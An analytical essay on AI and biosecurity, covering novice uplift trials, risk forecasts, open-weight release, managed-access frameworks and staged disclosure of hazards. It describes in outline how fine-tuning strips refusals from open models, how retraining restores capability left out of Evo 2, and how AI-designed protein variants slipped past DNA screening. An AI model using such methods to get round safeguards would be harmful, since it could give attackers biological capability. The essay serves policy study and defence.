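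The study found no "material uplift" in biology. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with AI and for those who used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model. Experts judged that 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biology plans contained expert-quality instruction, the lowest share among the four fields.

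Anthropic's and Amazon's results conflict less than they seem to. In a hypothetical test scored out of 100, a rise from 4 points to 10 would multiply the score by 2.5, but the 6-point gain would fall short of a threshold set at a 10-point gain. The two companies also tested different models on different tasks. Amazon's standard is useful for deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, but a model could fall below it and still help people somewhat. Both companies were testing their own products, and each decided what result would count as worrying.

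### Why tests, plans and laboratory work give different answers

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot why a loaf did not rise. The beginner can copy a correct answer into a test, write a sensible plan for the next loaf, and still ruin that loaf by kneading it badly. An experiment that measured all three would correctly find a large benefit from AI on the test, perhaps a smaller one in the plan, and none in the bread.

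The biology trials roughly fit this pattern. AI helped most where people had to find, understand or combine information, and its effect was smaller and less certain where they also had to do the work by hand. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review draws a similar conclusion. But the trials also differed in their participants, models and scoring, so they do not show how much of the difference is due to the type of task. The planning errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found also complicate the comparison, because they were failures of information in what looked like a test of manual skill.

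This supports the earlier point that publishing an article that gathers scattered material can save a reader much searching without removing the main obstacle. The laboratory trial shows how many novices the later obstacles stop, at least within eight weeks. The results are less reassuring about readers who already have practical skills, because none of these trials tested such people in a laboratory.

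### How the results changed estimates of risk

No trial measures the chance of an attack, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In a 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimates were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

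Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent without AI and 5.2 per cent with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, while the superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, so their ranking may not be reliable.

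The surprising results had only a modest effect on estimates of risk. Respondents to this survey estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

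The forecasters raised their median estimate to 0.7 per cent when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. They evidently thought that a fivefold increase in lab success would raise the risk much less than fivefold, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, time and the wish to do harm.

Respondents differed widely around these medians. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The surveys are useful for showing which evidence changes informed people's minds and by how much, but they are weak measurements of the risk itself. A team deciding whether to publish a paper could not safely use 0.3 per cent in the calculation in the second section.

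### Experts, longer trials and newer models

The most important group missing from these experiments is people with some training. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They are also more likely to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped, but no participant had much. No published trial appears to compare trained biologists' laboratory work with and without AI.

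Such trials would be hard to run. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for the AI-testing group METR (2026), points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and studying research with dangerous uses requires closer oversight.

More novices would probably finish in a longer trial, which would make the comparison more precise, and some who had stalled might get past a difficult step. A longer trial would also be more realistic, since an attacker does not have to stop after eight weeks. But more time could help the internet group as much as the AI group, so the AI would not necessarily look more useful.

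Newer models are the most pressing reason to repeat the laboratory trial. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR proposes running similar trials about twice a year. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the earlier failure involved mistakes that newer models avoid, so the forecasts may be too low.

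Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, has suggested a cheaper way to keep up with new models. Researchers would record in detail where AI helped or misled people in a large trial, then find or write test questions that reveal the same strengths and mistakes. They could test each new model on those questions without recruiting anyone. The method depends on the questions resembling real laboratory work, and many existing questions do not. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that existing tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. OpenAI's alternative has 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

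People can now usually get help from a chatbot, so comparing a new model with the internet alone no longer shows how much risk the model adds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used either the new model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, but it used the right comparison for judging marginal risk.

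Experiments on publication would also need to account for chatbots. A novice who finds a technical article can now ask a chatbot to explain the difficult parts, which could make the article more useful than it once was. But the chatbot might also have found the same sources without the article, in which case the article would add less.

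## Releasing AI model weights as a form of publication

A developer can publish an AI model much as an author publishes an article. The most important part of the release is the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes what outsiders gain from each part of a model. The code lets them judge the developer's ideas. If they also have the training data and enough computing power, they can build an equivalent model. If they have the code and the weights, they have the finished model.

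Releasing a model's weights is as hard to undo as publishing an article. Carter and Butchello write that once people can freely download the whole model, some version of it will probably always be available. A developer who discovers a danger a month later can post a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it and pass it on.

### How a model differs from an article

An article covers only the questions its author thought of, so a reader who gets stuck has to find another source or an expert. A chatbot's user can describe the problem and ask what to do. The answer may be wrong, as it often was in the trials with novices, but it concerns the user's own situation.

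A model can also combine sources that nobody has combined in print. In April 2026, three scientists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and thought the model very good at reconciling conflicting papers. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real study that was still unpublished. This is a single example, but it bears on the newsletter author's defence that everything in her article was already public, because a model may make a new connection for a user even if all the sources it learned from are public.

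Users can also train a released model further to make it better at a chosen task or stop it refusing requests, whereas someone who edits an article can add only what they know. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that people have already posted versions of many open models that no longer refuse. A developer who tests only the model as released therefore misses the modified versions that people will use.

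In one respect an article is easier to use. Anyone with a browser can read it, while a large model needs expensive computers and some technical skill. This barrier is lower than it sounds, because companies run open models for paying customers. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

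### How published text returns as tailored help

Developers train language models on articles and other text that people have published. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an automatic process adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The finished model does not store a copy of each article, although it may reproduce passages that occurred often. Its answers combine material from many texts to fit the user's question, often with no sign of where each part came from.

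Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences. One of these models, Evo 2, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. A developer or funder whom Carter and Butchello interviewed described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. On this view, a scientist who deposits a sequence in a public database is also contributing to future models.

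In the same way, someone who has never heard of the newsletter article's author might ask a chatbot a question and receive part of her analysis in reply. If dozens of other writers have made the same points, her article probably makes little difference to the model. It could matter more if she was the only one to connect certain facts. Many chatbots can also search the web, so a model may find her article and explain it to a user without having been trained on it.

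Wallace and colleagues write that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world rather than from reasoning. If so, what people publish will continue to affect what models can do, even as their reasoning improves.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Kimi

Developers have tried to make release less of a single irreversible step. In a staged release, a developer first offers a weaker or more restricted version and watches what people do with it. In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use its text generator GPT-2 to produce misleading text, so it published a small version first and the full weights later that year.

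Staged release gives outsiders time to study a weaker model and prepare for a stronger one. It can only inform the decision to release the full weights, because after that the developer has nothing left to withhold. It also works better for common harms than for rare ones. A few months may be enough to see whether a text generator greatly increases online spam, but not whether a model has raised the annual chance of a biological attack from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

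*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) states that no other major laboratory withheld a model from general release until April 2026. Anthropic then gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to vetted cybersecurity partners. Reports of unauthorised access emerged within days.

Some companies release a hosted version of a model before its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is very little time to detect misuse, and Moonshot may have delayed the weights for purely commercial reasons.

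### One model in two forms

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests. The developer can refuse some requests, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and give different users different versions of the model.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model on two sets of terms, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This arrangement is close to the partial publication that the advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers but had no system to provide.

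The developer of a hosted model can also correct its mistakes. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, it sent requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model instead. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they came into play in under 5 per cent of sessions. The rate was probably much higher among biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could have tightened the rules just as quickly. A developer that has released a model's weights can neither loosen nor tighten the safeguards on copies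 people already have.

Hosted access also has weaknesses. In at least three of the five cases Anthropic described in September, researchers had received substantial help before the company banned their accounts. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually answered risky questions only in general terms. SecureBio thought this would limit what beginners gained but might still give experienced people useful direction. It did not systematically test whether the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user. The safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists, several of whom complained about this to Teran. Everyone outside the company hosting a model has to trust its judgement about who deserves access.

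### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer who plans to release a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Refusals are a trained behavior that further training can remove, whereas knowledge the model never acquired should be harder to elicit.

Evo 2 is the best-known biological example. Its developers left the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. As they intended, the released model was poor at predicting how mutations affect such viruses.

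Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this protection lasts. They found that further training can restore some of the omitted capability, part of it quickly, though recovery was considerably harder across more distantly related groups of viruses. They conclude that developers should not rely on omission alone.

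The result is more a warning about the safeguard than evidence of a new weapon. Even after the extra training, the model's predictions agreed only loosely with laboratory measurements. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) says there was no known published study in which an AI model had designed a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested. But the people who released Evo 2 could not know in advance how much capability others would restore, and they cannot withdraw the model now that others have restored some.

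Leaving hazardous material out of training data has sometimes held up better in language models, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, but OpenAI's results were less encouraging. Before training gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology text. The two did about equally well on biology tests. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on half of a very large collection still learns most of what it would from the whole.

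Leaving more data out of training would make a model less useful for legitimate research. The viruses excluded from Evo 2's training data include those that vaccine designers most need to understand, so the model helps them less too. Leaving data out is also a weaker safeguard if the data remain easy to get elsewhere, which is one reason for proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels that would restrict the most sensitive data at the source.

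### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to judge what others could turn the model into. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, thought this did not address the main risk, because a determined attacker would modify the model.

To test what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers imagined a skilled, well-funded group that could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. Using OpenAI's own methods, they made one private version of gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity, then tested both. They published only an outline of what they had done and did not release the altered models.

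OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The strengthened gpt-oss scored one point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The strengthened gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, though often by a small margin. OpenAI says in the model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after being strengthened.

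SecureBio's tests gave slightly less reassuring results than OpenAI's own. On average, the strengthened model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an open model with web search from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The difference is small, but it shows that the findings can depend on the choice of test.

The study may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with rival open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. Other weaknesses could lead it to understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues concede that more, and more varied, training material or better tools might have brought out more capability. Most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The study also relied on 2025 techniques, and people can apply later ones to the same weights.

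OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked outsiders for comments. One of them, METR (2025), reviewed the method and did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Wallace and colleagues said the findings contributed to the decision to release, but described the added risk as small and warned that the results were noisy.

### Marginal risk compared with what?

Wallace and colleagues called the added risk small mainly because other open models were already nearly as capable, so they might have reached a different conclusion if they had used another baseline.

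Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts use a scale from 0 to 100 to score how much help a beginner can get with a hazardous task. A new open model scores 50, even after someone has altered it.

| What people could use otherwise | Score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 20 | 30 |
| A closed model whose safeguards work | 30 | 20 |
| The best open model already released | 45 | 5 |
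| A closed model whose safeguards fail | 60 | 0 |

A developer that releases only models that add no more than 10 points would withhold this one under the first two baselines and release it under the other two.

Most of the novice trials compare a model with the internet. That comparison makes sense for estimating how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, but it is less useful for assessing a single release in late 2026, when people can also consult many other models.

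How much risk an open release adds over closed models depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests as a rough upper limit on what an attacker might get out of a closed model. This is cautious when estimating the danger of closed models, but it makes an open release look safer by comparison. If the safeguards on closed models stop most people, an open model of the same ability adds much more risk than the comparison suggests.

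Other open models are the fairest baseline for the narrow question of what people could do tomorrow if this developer released nothing. Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis on comparisons with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer has little power to intervene after releasing weights. But each release changes the baseline for the next. In the example, if eight developers in turn each add 5 points to a starting score of 20, open models reach 60. Each developer has stayed within the 10-point rule, but together they have added 40 points, four times what it allows.

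Articles can add up in the same way. Wallace and colleagues say developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of modest releases does not make open models dangerous without any obvious jump. For instance, a developer could set a fixed ceiling and never release a model that scores above 55 in the example, whatever its rivals have released.

A ceiling that only one company observes soon loses its effect. Once a rival has released a model that scores 60, a careful company that stays at 55 gives up customers and research benefits but prevents almost no harm. The company also has to know where to set the ceiling. Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many test results without first settling how much risk is acceptable, and that nobody can turn the results into policy without such limits.

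### How far open models trail closed ones

What a developer gains by withholding weights depends on how soon someone else will release an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this for each open model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when released | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
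|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 177 |

On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was about six. The lags at release have shown no steady trend since 2024, and they cover only models the public could use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what the leading companies have built and what anyone can download is probably larger.

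Other measures give somewhat different figures. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind the American leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Willison noted that it scored below only Claude Opus 5.5 on another general index, ahead of the newest versions of Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using any single set of tests to measure the gap over several years, because each test reflects the period in which it was designed.

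None of these figures measures ability in biology, but they show that an open model has matched the general score of a closed model with biology safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled the overall score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1 had extra safeguards to prevent it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Sixty-four days after Fable 5.1's release, anyone could download a model with a similar general score and alter it. If Kimi is also comparable in biology, Anthropic's safeguards were the main barrier to using that level of ability for only about two months.

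A two-month delay can be valuable when defenders know how to use it. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time. Teran observes that biological vulnerabilities are far harder to patch, and nobody routinely develops, tests and distributes a new vaccine in two months. The delay gives biological defenders some time to improve DNA order screening or outbreak detection, if they had already begun.

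### Arguments for open release and for restriction

Researchers benefit most directly from open weights, because they can repeat a result, examine how a model works, adapt it to a new problem and keep using it if its developer closes down. Wei and colleagues, for example, could show the limits of omitting data from Evo 2's training only by working with the model itself. Closed biological models are harder to scrutinise. Teran notes that some companies give outsiders no access to their latest models, which may prevent some misuse but also leaves policymakers knowing less about what the models can do.

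Vetted researchers could do many such studies under managed access, as supporters of restriction can point out. But a developer that chooses its own critics may leave out the toughest ones, and uninvited outsiders have found faults in science before.

The argument about competition is mainly economic. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when it appeared, cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Cloutier and colleagues say that the best open models can now do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic rich. In biology, Teran expects private data to concentrate the most advanced capabilities in a few rich companies. Cheap open models reduce that concentration. But most of the economic benefit comes from ordinary uses such as programming, so it is a good reason to release general models and a much weaker reason to release a specialised model of dangerous viruses.

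The debate over access for poorer countries is more evenly balanced. People can download an open model without asking a company or showing that they belong to a respected institution. Carter and Butchello accept that checks on users tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. They also report that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

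A free model download is little use to a laboratory that lacks the computers or programmers to run it. For this reason, Carter and Butchello distinguish a model's openness from its accessibility, and argue that a hosted service with a simple interface may reach more people. They are probably right about small laboratories, but the argument is weaker for scientists in countries that a company has decided not to serve, some of whom went to considerable trouble to use Claude.

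In support of restriction, Goldsmith stresses in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that people can take, alter and share open models under assumed names, largely without formal oversight. He fears that a terrorist group could build on such models to develop biological weapons, though he grants that specialised design tools do not yet seem able to create or modify pathogens that are dangerous at scale. Because an outbreak would threaten every country, he thinks the United States and China share an interest in agreeing on norms.

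People who favour openness can reply that the measured benefit to novices in the laboratory has so far been small, and that a country which restricts its own developers mostly gives the advantage to developers elsewhere. The first reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and provides little evidence about people with more training. The second is stronger, and it is why Goldsmith wants an international agreement. But he also says that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions and that past violations have gone unpunished. A norm about software would be at least as hard to enforce, because software is much easier to hide than a weapons laboratory.

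The unilateralist's curse also gets worse as the number of developers grows. Very few companies can afford to train a leading general model, so an agreement among them is conceivable. Biological models are cheaper and far more numerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those it rated potentially dangerous were fully open. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that most developers did not consider the danger when deciding how to release their tools.

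### The NTI framework for biological AI models

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for these developers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, published it in January 2026. The framework replaces the choice between open and closed with four levels of risk and two forms of access.

| Risk level of the model | Who may have the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
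|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users whose specific project requires it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting a model relaxes the rules by one level, because the host can still monitor how people use it and refuse requests. Even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's requests, can reveal unusual behaviour. People who receive a full model at level 2 may share it only with other identified, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not share it at all.

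A model's level depends on how much it could help someone do harm. Carter and Butchello assign level 1 to a model that predicts whether proteins will interact, and level 4 to one built on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data. A model can move up if it has learned from new experimental data that nobody else has, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

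The checks on users become stricter in the same way. In the lightest check, the host confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. In the next, the host verifies the person's identity more firmly, perhaps by video call, and looks for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. For the full version of a level 4 model, the host also examines the project, for example by asking for grant documents or speaking to a colleague. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often do more than this before they fill a high-risk order.

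Some developers already use parts of the system for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, through a hosted service, while academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. Under the framework, developers would set similar limits on access for security reasons.

The hardest part of applying the framework may be deciding which level a model belongs to. Carter and Butchello say that assessing a model well requires knowing how biological weapons are developed, where such projects get stuck and who might attempt them, and that many developers lack this expertise. Their example of a level 2 model is large and widely applicable, trained on diverse genetic or protein sequences but not validated by experiment. Evo 2 fits most of that description, but researchers have since used it to design working viruses that infect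 bacteria, which might put it at a higher level. Under the framework, users should have to pass some check before downloading Evo 2, but it is already available to anyone.

Another obstacle is the yearly cost of computers, lawyers and staff to check applications. University teams also often lose the person who knew how the system worked. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and that shared platforms take over much of the work. A platform run by the US government might deter users abroad.

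Developers who restrict their models may also find it harder to publish their work. Many journals and funders require authors to share data and tools openly, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to release. A young scientist who follows the framework could lose a publication to a competitor who ignores it.

Carter and Butchello based their proposals on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop in September 2025. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what developers would accept, but they cannot show whether managed access would stop an attacker, who might join a legitimate institution, use somebody else's account or download one of the many capable tools that are already freely available.

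## How authors, journals and data holders withhold part of a result

Authors can publish their conclusions but withhold the method, share the data only with vetted people, or warn only the officials who can fix the problem. In the bird flu and botulinum disputes, scientists had to improvise such arrangements after finishing the work, and the arrangements worked poorly. Several groups have since tried to prepare similar arrangements in advance.

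### RAND's review procedure

RAND's biosecurity centre designed the procedure in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* for its own research. American scientists who find something worrying have few places to take it. The RAND team cites critics who say the government meant its advisory board to give technical help with difficult experiments, but officials have seldom consulted the board, which has given no such help since the bird flu dispute.

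The first review comes before a project is approved. The lead researcher fills in a form, usually in under half an hour, stating whether the work is likely to reveal a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known one, or make an existing one worse. Researchers who answer "no" can skip most of the remaining questions, while those who answer "yes" or "maybe" describe the information, who might misuse it and how much harm that could do, and suggest precautions. The researcher also lists the benefits, including any that the world would lose if the institution restricted the results.

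The second review takes place within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint, because by then the team should have a better idea of what it will find. The researcher estimates how likely various kinds of misuse are and how well anyone could prevent, detect or trace them. RAND accepts "I don't know" as an answer to the harder questions. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, so that managers can compare the answers with earlier ones and catch unexpected hazards.

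The answers produce two scores. Likelihood runs from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and consequence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Managers look up the pair in a five-by-five matrix, which puts the project in one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | What RAND recommends |
|---|---|
| Low | Continue, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Continue, but publish without hazardous details such as the method or sensitive data |
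| High | Continue, but release nothing publicly and share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Managers mainly consider the risk group, but they also read the researcher's written answers and can ask a panel of internal and external experts for advice. The managers make the final decision.

### How one score changes the decision

Suppose a policy institute wants to test how carefully 20 companies check the buyers of a sensitive product. Regulators would want to know how often the checks fail, while a hostile buyer would want to know which companies' checks fail. The institute scores the risk on RAND's two scales, multiplies the scores, and sets its own boundaries on the matrix: 4 or less is low risk, 5 to 9 is intermediate, 10 to 16 is high, and 20 or more is critical.

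Before the project starts, the lead researcher answers "maybe" to the opening question. Six weeks later, three companies have failed the test. She rates the likelihood that someone would misuse the list of their names at 3, and the consequence at 2 because she thinks the product is hard to use for harm. Multiplied together, the scores give 6, so the institute can publish the failure rate but must leave out the names and describe the test only in outline.

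A colleague accepts her likelihood score but thinks the product could kill many people, and gives the consequence a 4. This brings the total to 12, so the institute would publish nothing and brief only the regulators and the companies. The two researchers agree on the study's findings but disagree about what a buyer could do with the product, which the study didn't examine.

By the end of the project, the three companies have repaired their checks, and both researchers lower the likelihood to 1. Their totals are now 2 and 4, which are both low, so the institute can publish everything. Waiting has settled a disagreement that further argument might not have. But it helps only if somebody can repair the weakness and the public can do without the results in the meantime.

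The RAND team concedes that a matrix handles small probabilities badly. The lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance, which would mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths for an event that would kill a million people. In the second section's example, a tenfold error changed the best choice, yet an error of that size could leave the matrix score unchanged. RAND therefore advises managers to calculate the expected harm directly when an event is very unlikely but very severe. Biosecurity specialists worry most about such events, so the scores are probably more useful for sorting routine projects and for making people write down their reasons.

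Another weakness is that the researcher who wants to publish fills in the forms, and the researcher's employer decides. The RAND team acknowledges that self-regulation can fall short. It tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects, but it does not report testing whether two reviewers would give the same project the same scores.

### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that they found AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that the software failed to flag. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that a White House biosecurity official brought their paper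 to the workshop and told them they probably should not distribute it.

The team followed a practice from computer security, in which people who discover a flaw keep it confidential until the software's makers have fixed it. It worked privately with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, and published only after the companies had widely adopted improved software. The new version still missed a small fraction of the designs, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

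The team then had to decide how much to publish, because its methods might help someone look for remaining gaps. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted the team to withhold information.

The journal *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz told The Tech that this did not surprise him, because the team wanted to avoid replication by bad actors. A journal that requires enough detail for replication cannot control which readers use it.

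*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) presents its findings openly, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the sensitive data and software. *Science* accepted a later version of the paper after the team found someone else to decide who could have access. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Scientists who want restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

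Under the plan, IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before.

No agency had been willing to run such a system for the bird flu papers, but the Paraphrase Project was an easier case. The companies that most needed the details were few and already knew each other, and they could repair the weakness by updating software. With bird flu, health officials and vaccine designers in many countries might have needed the missing methods, and there was no equivalent of a software update to protect the public.

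### What outside readers can check

A reader without IBBIS's approval can follow the paper's argument and judge whether the published results support it, but cannot rerun the main experiment with the original data and code. The reader has to rely on the journal's reviewers and on approved scientists to check that experiment. If those scientists find an error, they may have more difficulty explaining it in public because they have promised to keep some of the evidence confidential.

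The biggest uncertainty is how many of the designs would be harmful, because the team never made any of the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that he viewed the work favourably. He thought laboratory tests would be an important check, but that the treaties against biological weapons might rule them out.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues have since studied the question in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Their study is not an independent check, because several of its authors, including Wittmann and Horvitz, also worked on the original paper. Other laboratories could probably do similar work without seeing the restricted files.

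A few years earlier, another team that used AI to design toxic chemicals chose a simpler form of restraint. David Relman of Stanford University told WBHM that the researchers published a warning but did not openly release the chemical structures or make any of the substances. This approach needs almost no resources, but it leaves most readers unable to check whether the warning was exaggerated. A mistaken alarm could last for years, as one did over the botulinum toxin.

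### Biosecurity Data Levels

Microsoft's arrangement covers a single paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes general rules for new pathogen data, because an AI model could learn dangerous skills from such data. It sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (almost all biological data) | None |
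| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Important traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Confirmed identity |
| BDL-3 | Dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make possible pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening before access |

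At the two highest levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing system and take out only results that had passed a safety check, as some users of medical records already do. Anyone who trained an AI model on highly hazardous data would have to leave the model's weights in the system.

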